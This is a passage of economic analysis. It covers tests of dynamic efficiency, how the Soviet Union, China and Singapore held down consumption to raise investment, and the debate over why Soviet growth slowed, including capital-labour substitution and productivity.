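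In Solow's model this is the golden rule again, because capital income is the share α of output and investment is the share s. The version by Abel and colleagues also holds when growth and returns are uncertain. To prove the inefficiency result, they suppose that people consume a little of this year's investment. Next year's output is then slightly lower, and the economy cuts next year's investment by the same amount so that consumption doesn't fall. If capital earns less than the economy invests, the cut shrinks as a fraction of investment over time. The economy can therefore continue like this forever, and the extra consumption at the start never reduces anyone else's consumption.

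Neither the United States nor Japan appeared to overinvest by this test. In the United States, capital income exceeded private investment by at least 8 percent of GNP in every year from 1929 to 1985. Capital income also exceeded investment in Japan in every year from 1960 to 1984, although Japan had seemed more likely to have overinvested. In 1984, Japan's investment was 28 percent of GNP and its capital income was 38 percent.

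Later studies have disputed how much of this income came from past investment. The largest correction is for land, because the accounts count land rent as capital income even though investment did not produce the land. Abel and colleagues knew this and put American land rents at about 5 percent of national income, too little to change their conclusion for the United States. But in *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency*, Geerolf (2018) estimates Japan's land rents at about 17 percent of GDP. As a rough check, subtracting 17 points from Japan's 1984 surplus of 9.4 percent turns it into a deficit of nearly 8 percent.

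Geerolf also corrects for the income of unincorporated businesses. A doctor with her own practice, for example, earns partly a return on her equipment and partly pay for her work. He assigns two thirds of such income to labour. After both corrections, none of the advanced economies in his data clearly passes the test for efficiency, and Japan and South Korea meet the condition for inefficiency. Ahn (2003), in *Are East Asian Economies Dynamically Efficient?*, had reached the weaker conclusion that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan do not satisfy the condition for efficiency, which does not prove that they are inefficient.

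*Dynamic efficiency in world economy* (Luo, Kinugasa and Kajitani, 2018) finds that China's investment exceeded its capital income throughout 1992–2014, so China fails the test for dynamic efficiency even without corrections. In the paper's comparison of large economies in this century, China's capital income minus investment is minus 4.9 percent of GDP, the only negative figure reported. India's is the next lowest, at plus 9.7 percent. The paper also corrects the figures for several other countries to account for land, self-employment and production taxes, which typically lowers them by 15 to 25 percentage points. The tax correction is doubtful because international accounting rules already exclude production taxes from the measure of capital income used, but China's result doesn't depend on it.

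The table combines these results. The uncorrected gaps for the United States and Japan come from Abel and colleagues, and the others from Luo and colleagues. The last column follows Geerolf, except that it follows Ahn for Taiwan and Luo and colleagues for China.

| Economy | Capital income minus investment, before corrections | Verdict after corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | +8% to +25% of GNP (1929–85) | Efficiency not established |
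| Japan | +5% to +18% of GNP (1960–84) | Inefficient |
| South Korea | +14.9% of GDP (this century) | Inefficient, if no longer catching up |
| Taiwan | +10.7% of GDP (this century) | Efficiency not established |
| China | −4.9% of GDP (this century) | Inefficient |

### The dispute over capital income

The Chinese result has another weakness, unrelated to land and self-employment. The Chinese figures include all investment, whereas Abel and colleagues excluded government capital from their test. A public road or flood barrier may be valuable without earning any recorded income for its owner. Chinese public investment was about 17 percent of GDP in 2015–19, according to the Lowy Institute's breakdown. Subtracting it from total investment, with capital income unchanged, turns a deficit of about 5 percent of GDP into a surplus of about 12 percent. This overcorrects, since some public projects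 charge for their services and others raise private profits. Still, the conclusion about China depends partly on the value of its public works, which the test can't measure. Direct estimates of the return on Chinese capital in the early 2000s were also well above the growth rate.

Monopoly profits bias tests of efficiency in both directions. Part of what firms earn comes from charging more than their costs rather than from a return on investment, so Geerolf argues that the test makes economies look more efficient than they are. Market power also pushes the interest rate that savers receive below the marginal product of capital, so comparing interest rates with growth makes economies look less efficient than they are. Ball and Mankiw (2023), in *Market Power in Neoclassical Growth Models*, estimate the gap between the interest rate and the marginal product at about 4 percentage points. Using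 a new test that allows for market power, they find the United States efficient.

İmrohoroğlu (2023) adds in *MPK < g* that researchers usually measure the average return on capital, although the theory concerns the marginal return. With diminishing returns, an economy's capital can earn a good return on average even if its newest projects earn little.

Land also poses a theoretical problem for anyone who thinks an economy has too much capital. Land doesn't wear out, and its rents grow along with the economy. If investors required a return no higher than the growth rate, the stream of future rents would be worth an infinite amount. In a simple model:

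value of land = yearly land rent / (return on capital − growth rate)

If land rents are 5 percent of output and the return on capital is one percentage point above the growth rate, land is worth about five years' output. As the return falls toward the growth rate, land becomes more expensive and absorbs savings that would otherwise go into excess capital. In a model with untaxed land, this rules out dynamic inefficiency. Taxes on land break this mechanism. In İmrohoroğlu's model of the US economy, a tax of about 6 percent on land sales is enough for the return on capital to fall below the growth rate.

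Of the three findings of inefficiency in East Asia, the one for Japan seems the best supported. It is based on a large and plausible correction, and Japan had largely finished catching up by the end of the period.

### Economies that are still catching up

The golden rule compares economies that have settled into steady growth. Abel and colleagues repeat a warning from Phelps that nobody can strictly judge an economy's path "prior to eternity". Ray's *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality* states the theorem behind the rule for economies whose capital stays above the golden-rule level in the long run, so it does not apply to an economy that invests heavily for 30 years and then stops.

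Suppose, for example, that a country invests 45 percent of its output and its productivity grows 7 percent a year while it adopts foreign technology. Its labour force grows 1 percent a year, its capital depreciates 5 percent a year, and capital's share of income is one third. Investment exceeds capital income by 12 percent of output every year, so the country fails the test badly. Yet its capital-output ratio approaches only 3.5, because output grows almost as fast as the country can add capital.

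Now suppose the country has caught up, and its productivity growth drops to 2 percent. The golden-rule ratio is then 4.2, and the country's ratio is 3.5, so it still has less capital than would maximise its consumption. It can keep its ratio at 3.5 by investing 28 percent of output. If it cuts its investment rate to that level, it never had too much capital in the sense of the theorem, although its households might have preferred to consume more while it was catching up. If it keeps investing 45 percent, the ratio rises to 5.6, well above the golden-rule ratio.

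The most important question is therefore whether a country lowers its investment rate when its growth slows. Geerolf puts little weight on his result for South Korea because the country developed so recently that it may still have been accumulating the capital it needed. He does not think this explanation applies to Japan.

Whether China invests too much is harder to judge. It still invests about 40 percent of GDP, although its growth has slowed to roughly half its rate in the 2000s. If China kept this investment rate permanently, it would be well above the golden rule with a capital share of one third, but almost exactly at it with a share of 40 percent. China's low capital per worker justifies this rate less than it seems to, because China already has more productive capital relative to its output than the United States. Chinese workers have less capital mainly because they produce less,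 so more investment will be worthwhile only if their productivity also keeps catching up.

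## How consumption was held down to make room for investment

An economy that raises its investment rate without borrowing more abroad has to consume a smaller share of its output. Whether people end up consuming less than before depends on how fast output grows in the meantime:

consumption at the end ÷ consumption at the start = (new share ÷ old share) × (1 + growth rate)^years

Suppose output grows 9 percent a year for ten years while consumption's share of output falls from 50 to 36 percent. Output ends up 2.37 times as large, so consumption is 70 percent higher than at the start. If output grows only 2 percent a year and consumption's share falls from 80 to 60 percent, output ends up 1.22 times as large and consumption about 9 percent lower. The second economy would have needed growth of 2.9 percent a year to keep consumption level. It resembles the United States, where households and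 government together consumed 81.6 percent of GDP in 2025 and output grew 2.1 percent.

People in the first economy also gave something up, since they consume 28 percent less than they would have with the same growth and an unchanged share. But this comparison overstates their sacrifice if the extra investment caused part of the growth.

### Soviet industrialisation, 1928–1940

In 1928 about four in five Soviet workers farmed, and investment was 8 percent of output. By the mid-1930s, according to Allen, the investment rate exceeded 20 percent. The government raised it through three policies. Planners sent more of the new machinery and construction back into heavy industry, as Fel'dman had recommended. They set ambitious output targets for factories and gave them bank credit to meet those targets even at a loss, an arrangement economists call a soft budget constraint. The state also forced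 peasants to hand over grain at low prices.

Because planners decided what factories made, they could hold consumption down without persuading anyone to save. When they allocated steel to machine tools instead of bicycles, there were fewer bicycles to buy, however much workers earned. According to *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2014), the government printed rubles to pay for the expansion, which caused inflation, and then imposed price controls and rationing. City dwellers bought most of their goods on ration cards at the lowest prices. Peasants paid much higher "commercial" prices for manufactured goods and sold their own produce at low wholesale prices.

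The state gave villages grain delivery quotas and then forced peasants into collective farms. Peasants slaughtered their livestock, and farm output fell sharply. In VoxEU's *Stalin and Soviet industrialisation*, the same economists report more than 6,500 peasant riots in March 1930 alone, with 1.4 million participants. The famine that followed killed about 6 million people. Cheremukhin and colleagues consider these deaths avoidable, because farm output in 1931–33 was still above what the population needed to survive. People starved because of how the state collected and distributed food. In 1933 the state introduced internal passports to stop villagers from fleeing to the towns.

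Economists disagree about whether consumption per head rose in the 1930s. Abram Bergson, using the data available in the 1950s, found that it did not. Allen estimates that it rose by one quarter, and attributes the difference to newer evidence and better price indexes. The estimates depend heavily on the choice of prices, as in the earlier example of machines and bread. Even on Allen's estimate, the gains went to people who lived in cities or moved there, not to peasants who stayed in their villages.

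Ofer counts household consumption together with public services, mainly education and health. By this measure, Soviet consumption fell from 73 percent of GNP in 1928 to 64 percent in 1950 and 55 percent in 1980. Its share was typically at least ten points lower than in other countries. Total consumption still more than tripled between 1950 and 1980, because GNP roughly quadrupled. When growth slowed, planners cut the increases in consumption first. Ofer thinks this discouraged workers and slowed growth further.

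### What the forced grain deliveries contributed

A common view of Soviet history holds that the peasants financed industrialisation. It goes back to the economist Yevgeni Preobrazhensky, who proposed in 1926 that the state fund heavy industry by keeping farm prices low relative to the prices of manufactured goods. Allen tested this view by simulating how the Soviet economy would have developed under different policies.

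Allen starts from an economy in which firms hire workers only while each one adds at least as much value as the wage, and peasants sell food freely. The sector that makes machinery and buildings reinvests 7 percent of its output in itself, as it did in the 1920s. He then adds Stalin's three policies one at a time and calculates how much capital outside agriculture the economy would have had in 1939.

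| Simulated economy | Capital in 1939, billion 1937 rubles | Increase over previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1920s investment pattern, profit-seeking firms, free food markets | 162.9 | – |
| Heavy industry reinvests 23 percent instead of 7 | 258.7 | 59% |
| Output targets and soft budgets added | 318.0 | 23% |
| Collectivised farming added | 343.9 | 8% |

The actual capital stock was 136.3 billion rubles in 1928 and 344.7 billion in 1939. Allen describes the second row as a jump of 90 percent, but that figure is the increase over the 1928 stock. Reinvestment in heavy industry accounts for just over half of the extra capital, soft budgets for a third and collectivisation for a seventh. The ranking does not depend on the order in which the three are added. If heavy industry reinvests only 7 percent, soft budgets add 18 percent to the capital stock and collectivisation adds 4 percent.

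Soft budgets had such a large effect because many people in the countryside had little productive work. A factory with an output target and easy credit hired workers whom a profit-seeking firm would have turned away, and some of what they made was machinery. Collectivisation worked mainly by driving people off the land. Low state prices reduced farm incomes, while deportation and terror pushed more peasants into the cities. Collectivisation lowered output, investment and consumption in the mid-1930s and brought only small gains towards the end of the decade. Reinvestment in heavy industry, by contrast, raised simulated consumption per head by 1940, as Fel'dman had predicted.

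The last simulation comes within about 0.2 percent of the actual 1939 stock. This match gives only limited support to Allen's conclusion, which depends on simulations of hypothetical economies that cannot be checked against data. In particular, the small figure for collectivisation depends on how strongly he assumes migration responds to the gap between urban and rural incomes.

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, compare Stalin's economy with one in which the productivity trends and market distortions of tsarist Russia had continued. They conclude that his policies cost citizens the equivalent of 24 percent of their consumption in 1928–40. After 1940 citizens would have gained the equivalent of 16 percent, an upper bound that leaves out the Second World War and assumes that productivity returned to its pre-1913 growth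 rate. Over a lifetime, someone born in 1928 would still have been 1 percent worse off, before counting the costs of repression. Other assumptions could easily turn that small lifetime loss into a gain, so the large early loss is the firmer result.

The two sides disagree less than these numbers suggest. According to the VoxEU summary, both conclude that the Soviet Union would have done better to keep the New Economic Policy, the mixed economy of the 1920s in which peasants sold their produce freely. Both also give output targets a large role. In their later paper, Cheremukhin and colleagues find that tsarist industry employed far too few people, probably because monopolies restricted output. Removing this distortion accounts for 4.2 percentage points of the 4.4% annual growth in Soviet GDP per head. Poor industrial productivity, by itself, subtracted 2.9 points a year.

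Their method can't fully separate output targets from collectivisation, because paying farm workers less than they produce would show up in the data in the same way. Allen's simulation separates the two, so it is the better evidence on collectivisation, even though it depends on the migration assumption. If the simulation is roughly right, the Soviet Union could have reached most of its high investment rate without collectivisation, which caused the famine.

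### China's household income and saving

China's first attempt at very high investment resembled the Soviet one. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958–61, Mao Zedong's government moved millions of peasants into steelmaking and construction, and took grain from villages on the basis of inflated harvest reports. Most estimates of deaths in the resulting famine lie between 15 and 45 million. The investment rate then collapsed, reaching a record low in 1962.

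China's high investment after 1990 did not require consumption to fall. Carnegie Endowment (2024) estimates that household income grew 7 to 8 percent a year while GDP grew 10 to 11 percent. At that pace, household income doubles in about a decade, even though its share of GDP shrinks.

Household consumption became a very small share of China's GDP. In 2023 it was 39 percent, according to McMahon (2025), compared with an average of 59 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to *China's High Savings* (Zhang, Brooks and colleagues, 2018), China's GDP per head was similar to Brazil's, but its consumption per head was only about the same as Nigeria's.

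Households can consume a small share of GDP because they receive little of it or because they save much of what they receive:

household consumption share = household income share × (1 − household saving rate)

Zhang and colleagues report that household income fell from 67 percent of GDP in the late 1990s to 58 percent in 2008, while the household saving rate rose from about 25 to about 30 percent of income. These figures imply that household consumption fell from about 50 to about 41 percent of GDP. The lower income share accounts for roughly two thirds of that drop. This split is approximate because the saving rates come from household surveys, which record less saving than the national accounts do.

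Part of the fall in the income share came from wages. Millions of people were leaving farms for factories, and state companies laid off over 27 million workers between 1997 and 2002, so employers could hire without raising pay as fast as productivity rose. Companies kept much of the resulting profit. In The East is Read's *Part I of Xu Gao*, the economist Xu Gao argues that China's saving is high mainly because company profits, especially those of state companies, do not reach households.

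This explanation fits the 2000s better than later years. Zhang and colleagues find that corporate saving surged after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, but that by 2017 it was in line with the global average. State companies pay out only 22 percent of their profits as dividends, about ten percentage points less than private Chinese companies, but they also earn less. Xu's argument still has some merit, because households gain little from profits that stay in a state company, whereas profits that a private company retains make its shareholders richer.

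### What low deposit rates cost households

Until 2015, China's central bank capped the interest rates banks could pay on deposits. Banks paid savers about 4 percent in years when nominal GDP grew by as much as 20 percent. This let banks lend cheaply to companies at savers' expense. For example, if households hold deposits worth 80 percent of GDP and earn five percentage points less than they would in a free market, they lose 4 percent of GDP a year.

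Lee, Syed and Liu (2012), in *Is China Over-Investing and Does it Matter?*, estimate that the hidden transfer to borrowers averaged 4 percent of GDP a year. Almost all of it came from households. Small and medium-sized companies, which paid more for credit than large ones, contributed only 0.2 percent of GDP, according to MacroBusiness' *IMF discovers Chinese over-investment* (2012). Pettis (2012), in *The IMF on Overinvestment in China*, roughly estimates the transfer from households at 5 to 8 percent of GDP. His figure is higher partly because it includes the wide gap between lending and deposit rates, which helped banks rebuild their capital after earlier losses.

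Pettis also argues that this subsidy explains most of the collapse in the household share of GDP. On the lower estimate, that is probably too strong, because a transfer that stays at 4 percent of GDP lowers the household income share by four points in total. It can directly explain at most four points of the nine-point fall up to 2008, and less if part of the transfer already existed in the 1990s. On Pettis's own estimate, it could explain most of the fall, but only if nearly all of the transfer was new.

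Low deposit rates seem to have reduced consumption by taking income from households rather than by changing the share of it they saved. They could have raised that share, because a family that wants a certain sum for retirement has to put more aside if its savings earn little, but Zhang and colleagues find hardly any evidence of this. One earlier study found that a one-point fall in the interest rate raised the household saving rate by about half a point. Zhang and colleagues find no effect once they control for regional differences in income.

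### Why Chinese households save so much

The largest cause of the rise in household saving was probably that families had fewer children, partly because of the one-child policy of 1980. Parents with fewer children spend less on them and need more savings for old age, because family support provides about half of elderly people's income. Urban families with twins save about 10 percentage points less of their income than those with one child. Zhang and colleagues attribute half of the rise in household saving since the 1980s to demographic change. They attribute a quarter to housing reform, which made families buy their homes, 17 percent to weaker social insurance and 8 percent to inequality. They warn that these shares are rough because the causes reinforce one another.

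As China moved away from central planning, social insurance weakened, and people saved to protect themselves against illness and old age. The scheme that had given 90 percent of rural people cheap basic health care collapsed in the 1980s. Patients paid 20 percent of the country's health costs themselves in 1978 and 60 percent in 2000. Average urban pensions fell from nearly 80 percent of wages to below 50 percent.

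The government has since rebuilt much of this insurance, but benefits remain low. *Reforms to Reduce China's High Household Savings* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts government health spending at about 3.5 percent of GDP, compared with 7.2 percent in the OECD and 5.0 percent in emerging economies. It finds that a 10 percent increase in this spending is associated with a 0.8 percentage point fall in the rural saving rate over the medium term, with a limited effect on urban households.

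Residence permits, known as *hukou*, also hold down consumption. China introduced them in 1958 to classify people as urban or rural, and over 200 million people now live in cities without an urban permit or full access to urban services. Rhodium Group's *How can China boost consumption* states that migrant workers save nearly twice as much as urban households. Xu and colleagues find a smaller difference in a statistical analysis of household survey data, where urban households without an urban permit save 6.8 percentage points more of their income than those with one. This is the better estimate of the permits' own effect, since migrants also differ from other city dwellers in ways that affect saving.

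We can judge how much these policies matter by what reversing them would do. The IMF estimates that doubling rural social spending would raise consumption by a cumulative 2.4 percentage points of GDP over five years, and that granting urban permits to 200 million migrants would add 0.6 points (Garcia-Macia 2026, *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth*). The IMF's full package of recommended reforms would add about 4 points, only a fifth of the gap in consumption between China and the OECD average. Most of the gap must therefore come from factors these reforms would hardly change within five years, such as China's age structure and the share of GDP that households receive.

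### Compulsory saving in Singapore

Singapore made saving compulsory through the Central Provident Fund, which the colonial government set up in 1955 as a social security scheme with individual accounts. Employees and employers each contributed 5 percent of the wage at first and 25 percent by 1984. On a $100 wage, the employer then paid $125 and the worker took home $75, so 40 percent of the cost of labour went into the fund. Young reports that contributions peaked in 1985 at 14.9 percent of GNP, or 36 percent of national saving.

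Workers owned their balances but had little control over them. They could use the money to buy housing, usually from the state housing agency, or government shares. Otherwise they could withdraw only part of it, even at retirement. In 1980 the fund held 95 percent of its assets in government securities. The government also ran large surpluses. In the 1980s its revenue was about a quarter of GNP, and it used only 58 percent of that for current spending, which left about 10 percent of GNP for investment and other assets. It lent heavily to public agencies that built industrial estates and housed more than 70 percent of the population.

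Singapore's compulsory fund contributions did not raise total saving one for one, because people who must save through a fund can save less elsewhere. *Saving and investment* (Hopf 2009) finds that lower voluntary and public saving offset the fund's short-term effects, but that the fund raised saving in the long run. Income growth had the strongest influence on saving. Saving took off after independence in 1965 mainly because voluntary saving increased as the working share of the population rose. Singapore did not save much more than one would expect from other successful Asian economies with a similar age structure and external position.

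Hopf estimates that the government nevertheless controlled at least 80 percent of national saving between 1965 and 1999, though it made the final investment decision for only two thirds of that money. Much of the government's own investment went abroad, so not all of the saving became investment in Singapore. He also calculates that the country could have reduced its saving over the period by at least 3 percent of GNP without making its capital any less productive. Some of the consumption Singaporeans gave up therefore seems to have been unnecessary.

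### Postal saving, directed credit and foreign capital

Japan and South Korea had no compulsory saving scheme on this scale. In Japan, post offices across the country took small deposits and offered tax-free interest up to a limit. The Ministry of Finance then lent the money to public corporations and development banks. Postal accounts were voluntary, but households that wanted to save had few attractive alternatives.

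South Korea's government took control of the commercial banks in 1961 and steered cheap loans to exporters and later to heavy industry. Hopf cites research by Robert Wade showing that the governments of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to increase investment and direct it to particular uses. Directed credit mainly changes who invests. It lowers consumption only indirectly, because depositors earn less and families that can't get a loan have to save before they buy.

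Foreign capital lets a country invest more without consuming less at the time. Singapore used it far more than its neighbours did. Young puts Singapore's net inflow of long-term direct investment between 1975 and 1984 at $11.6 billion, compared with $0.9 billion for Taiwan and $0.4 billion for South Korea, which had a much larger population. South Korea borrowed instead, and by the mid-1980s its foreign debt was about half of its GNP.

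A country that uses foreign capital later pays profits to investors and interest to lenders. In 1990, 35.9 percent of Singapore's GDP went to foreign companies and resident foreigners. If the investment adds more to output than foreigners take out, the country can gain without ever lowering its consumption. China relied much less on foreign capital. Lee and colleagues find that domestic saving financed most Chinese investment, which made a crisis less likely but held down household consumption.

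### Coercion and growth

Of the ways to hold down consumption, only forced grain collection required mass violence. It took food from people who had little to spare, and in the Soviet case it probably added little to investment. Reinvestment in heavy industry added more to investment than any other Soviet policy, and it required state control over what factories produced but not collective farms.

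Compulsory contributions, residence permits and caps on deposit rates required milder legal force. A provident fund works much like a payroll tax, which democracies also collect, although few voters would accept a rate of 40 percent of labour costs. Deposit caps are harder for savers to notice, but they work only if savers can't easily move their money elsewhere. In China, the caps lost much of their effect once banks and other lenders began offering products with higher returns.

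Fast growth made these measures much easier to bear. As Singapore raised employers' and workers' contributions from 5 to 25 percent of wages each between 1955 and 1984, take-home pay fell from 90 to 60 percent of labour costs. If labour costs per worker grow 6 percent a year, roughly the rate at which Singapore's GDP per head grew between 1960 and 1985, take-home pay still more than triples over those 29 years. If they grow 2 percent a year, it rises by only 18 percent over the same period.

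Voluntary saving and foreign investment both depended on growth. Households saved more as their incomes rose, and foreign companies invested because they expected high profits. Much of that growth came from catching up with richer countries, which the United States cannot do.

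## Diminishing returns in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union continued to invest about 30 percent of its output until the late 1980s, but its economic growth kept slowing. The table gives average annual growth rates in percent, from Ofer's figures as Allen presents them.

| | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
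| Capital | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Labour | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Productivity | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Over these 35 years, output grew a little more than fourfold, while capital grew almost fifteenfold. In the early 1980s, each additional ruble of capital came with about a fifth as much extra output as in the 1950s.

To keep capital growing faster than output, an economy has to invest an ever larger share of its output. If capital grows 6.3 percent a year and output 2 percent, as in 1980–85, the capital-output ratio rises about 4 percent a year, and the investment rate has to rise just as fast. A country that starts by investing 30 percent of its output has to invest 45 percent after ten years and 60 percent after 17. Soviet planners raised the investment share at constant prices, but not enough to keep capital growing as fast as it had in the 1950s.

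This explains why capital growth slowed, but in the 1980s capital was still growing three times as fast as output. Economists disagree about why the capital produced so little. Some think productivity stopped improving, while others think capital could not replace labour once workers became scarce. Allen thinks planners chose bad projects.

### Falling productivity growth

The productivity row in the table comes from growth accounting with a Cobb–Douglas production function, using Abram Bergson's weights of 0.62 for labour, 0.33 for capital and 0.05 for land. Output growth fell by 3.7 percentage points between the 1950s and 1980–85. With these weights, slower capital growth accounts for about 1.1 points of the fall, slower growth of labour and land for about 0.5, and slower productivity growth for the remaining 2.1.

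Soviet national accounts did not record interest on capital as income, so researchers had to assume a rate of return to obtain the weights. Most chose 12 percent. Assuming 6 percent instead raises estimated productivity growth in the 1960s from 1.5 to 2.1 percent a year. The assumed rate affects the estimated level of productivity growth much more than its decline over time.

Bergson also tried to separate technological progress from other influences on productivity, such as education, bad weather and the movement of workers from farms to factories. According to Ofer, Bergson found that technological progress in the material sectors, which exclude most services, slowed from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to 1.0 percent in the 1960s and 0.2 percent in 1970–75.

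Ofer blames this partly on how the Soviet Union organised innovation. Research institutes were separate from factories and often knew little about what factories needed. Factory managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they avoided new products and methods that would interrupt production. They also had no competitors to force them to improve. Even an industry with its own laboratories could neglect research. Glavneftemash, which made two thirds of the country's oil-field equipment, switched its research facilities to ordinary production to meet demand for drilling rigs.

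The timing is a problem for this explanation. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) points out that these institutions had existed for decades and did not change around 1970, when productivity growth stopped. Ofer partly answers this objection by arguing that planning became harder as the economy produced more kinds of goods, and that the Soviet Union found it increasingly difficult to borrow Western technology cheaply. The same institutions could therefore have done more damage in 1975 than in 1955.

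Vinokurov and Guryanov (2025), in *Macroeconomic consequences of Khrushchev's economic reforms*, put the turning point earlier. They estimate that Soviet GDP per head fell 12 percent below its long-term trend from 1963, and link this to the government's decision in late 1962 to abandon its decentralisation of economic management. Their trend is a weighted average of Norway and Japan, with weights chosen to match GDP estimates for the years 1 to 1820. This is a weak basis for dating a break to a single year. Because capital growth slowed while the investment rate rose, they also infer that investment became less efficient. But this combination occurs whenever the capital-output ratio rises fast enough, whatever the cause.

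### Capital that could not replace labour

Weitzman (1970), in *Soviet postwar economic growth and capital labor substitution*, questioned the production function behind these productivity figures. A Cobb–Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. This means that if wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms that minimise their costs use about 10 percent more capital per worker. Weitzman instead used a function in which the elasticity can take other values:

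Y = A × [h × K^(−p) + (1 − h) × L^(−p)]^(−1/p)

Here h sets the relative importance of capital, and the elasticity is 1/(1 + p). From Soviet data, he estimated h at 0.639 and p at 1.481, which gives an elasticity of 0.403. If the elasticity were zero, an extra machine without an operator would add nothing to output. At 0.4 it adds something, but far less than under Cobb–Douglas.

The table shows what happens when capital per worker doubles three times with no change in technology. Capital's share of income is one third at the start, and all values start at 100.

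| Capital per worker | Output per worker, elasticity 1 | Output per worker, elasticity 0.4 | Marginal product of capital, elasticity 1 | Marginal product of capital, elasticity 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 126 | 118 | 63 | 26 |
| 400 | 159 | 126 | 40 | 6 |
| 800 | 200 | 129 | 25 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, every doubling of capital per worker adds 26 percent to output per worker. If it is 0.4, the third doubling adds less than 3 percent, and no amount of capital can raise output per worker more than 31 percent above its starting level. Soviet capital grew about ninefold relative to labour between 1950 and 1985, which is slightly more than three doublings.

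A low elasticity can also explain the fast growth of the 1950s if capital was very scarce at first. With a starting capital share of 80 percent, the three doublings add 62, 37 and 18 percent to output per worker. According to Ofer, Weitzman's later estimates imply a share like this for Soviet industry in 1950, falling to 27 percent by 1978. Bergson calculated that estimates of this kind imply a return on capital of at least 38 percent in 1950 and only 6 percent in 1969. Ofer expects that the return fell, but less steeply.

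Allen tested how much of Soviet history Weitzman's function could reproduce. He put it into Solow's growth model, used actual investment rates from 1928 onwards, left out the war years and assumed no productivity growth. The simulated GDP per head for 1989 came within 10 percent of the actual figure. In the simulation, capital accumulation raises output quickly while the countryside has underemployed workers to move into factories, and much more slowly once those workers run out.

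Evidence from factories fits this explanation. The share of first-shift jobs that factories could not fill rose from 1 percent in 1960 to 12 percent in 1985. In the 1970s, a research director at Gosplan said that a labour shortage left 10 to 12 percent of newly added capital idle. Popov reports that by the late 1980s machine-building plants had only 63 workers for every 100 machines.

### Two readings of the same data

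Easterly and Fischer repeated the estimate with data for 1950–87 and found an elasticity of 0.37. They concluded that productivity had grown at a steady rate and that output growth slowed because the marginal product of capital fell. Popov reproduces their figures for productivity growth, in percent a year, under each assumption.

| Elasticity | 1950–59 | 1960–69 | 1970–79 | 1980–87 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
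| 1 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The slowdown in productivity disappears because a low elasticity makes capital's share of income fall as capital accumulates. Growth accounting then gives less weight to capital growth in later decades, and so attributes more of the actual growth to productivity. Ofer agrees with a later statement by Weitzman that statistics alone are not enough to decide between the two readings.

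Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, then found an error in Easterly and Fischer's equation. The equation allowed productivity growth to differ between decades, but it made the level of productivity jump whenever the growth rate changed. For example, if productivity grows 2 percent a year for ten years, it ends up 22 percent above its starting level. If growth then slows to 1 percent a year, productivity should keep rising from that level. Their equation instead applied the new rate to all the years since the start, which would make productivity drop at once to about 10 percent above its starting level. Actual output had no such jumps, so the equation could fit the data well only with nearly the same productivity growth rate in every decade. Their finding of steady productivity growth was therefore partly a result of this error.

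Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*, finds that correcting the trend raises the estimated elasticity of substitution from 0.37 to 0.75. Productivity growth falls from 2.9 percent a year in the 1950s to −0.1 percent in the 1980s. The margins of error also become much larger. According to Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare concluded that the data provide almost no information about the elasticity but do indicate that technical progress slowed.

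Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but still found a low elasticity with a modified model. Saul notes that productivity growth declines strongly in the modified model too, so the model no longer supports their original claim that the slowdown came from capital alone.

Other estimates vary widely. Nakamura (2015), in *Productivity versus elasticity*, finds an elasticity of about 0.25 and falling productivity growth, and considers it reasonable to blame both for the slowdown. Saul gets 0.69 instead of 0.37 by replacing only the CIA's output and labour figures with those of the Conference Board, a business research group. All these estimates for the whole economy are below 1, so returns to capital probably fell faster than a Cobb–Douglas function implies. But the estimates that correct or avoid the error in the trend also find that productivity growth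 declined, so low substitutability explains at most part of the slowdown.

### Old factories and Siberian minerals

Weitzman's theory also has to explain why Japan, whose investment rate rose along a similar path, did so much better. Japan was poorer than the Soviet Union in 1950, but by 1989 its GDP per head was $17,757, compared with $7,078 in the Soviet Union. If the reasons capital cannot easily replace labour are purely technical, Japan should have run into the same problem.

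Allen therefore thinks the low Soviet elasticity is an illusion. He blames two changes in investment policy in the 1960s. Planners spent more on modernising old factories and less on building new ones, and they moved mining and energy production to Siberia as deposits further west ran down.

Electricity and steel show how much the choice of projects mattered. In 1970, 20 percent of investment in electricity generation went into re-equipping, rebuilding and expanding existing plants, compared with 60 percent in iron and steel. Over the next decade, these shares rose to 34 and 80 percent. Between 1975 and 1985, the capital stock in electricity grew by 70 percent and output by 50 percent. In iron and steel, capital grew by 55 percent and employment by 9 percent, but output by only 10 percent.

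The steel industry had done better when it built on new sites. Eight new plants accounted for five eighths of the increase in steel output between 1960 and 1980. They were large enough to produce efficiently, while many older plants were too small or had no room to expand. Gosplan studies found that adding capacity at an old plant cost 55 percent more than at a new site. Modernisation did not save labour either. Plants in the Russian republic that received money for reconstruction in the early 1970s increased their workforces by 18 percent. Planners had no agreed standard for how many workers a rebuilt plant needed, so managers could keep extra workers and equipment in reserve for future targets.

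Mining became more expensive as deposits ran down. Iron miners had to remove 5 tons of rock for each ton of commercial ore in 1977 and 8 tons in 1982. Coal mines increased their capital by 62 percent and their employment by a quarter between 1975 and 1985, but produced only 4 percent more coal.

In oil, capital grew 2.4-fold over the same decade and employment grew by a quarter. Output must have risen by about 21 percent. Allen's statement that it fell by 21 percent must be a slip, because his table shows the industry's productivity falling by 21 percent, which is what these inputs imply if output rose by about that much. The extra oil was very expensive. Energy's share of industrial investment rose from 28 to 39 percent, not counting pipelines.

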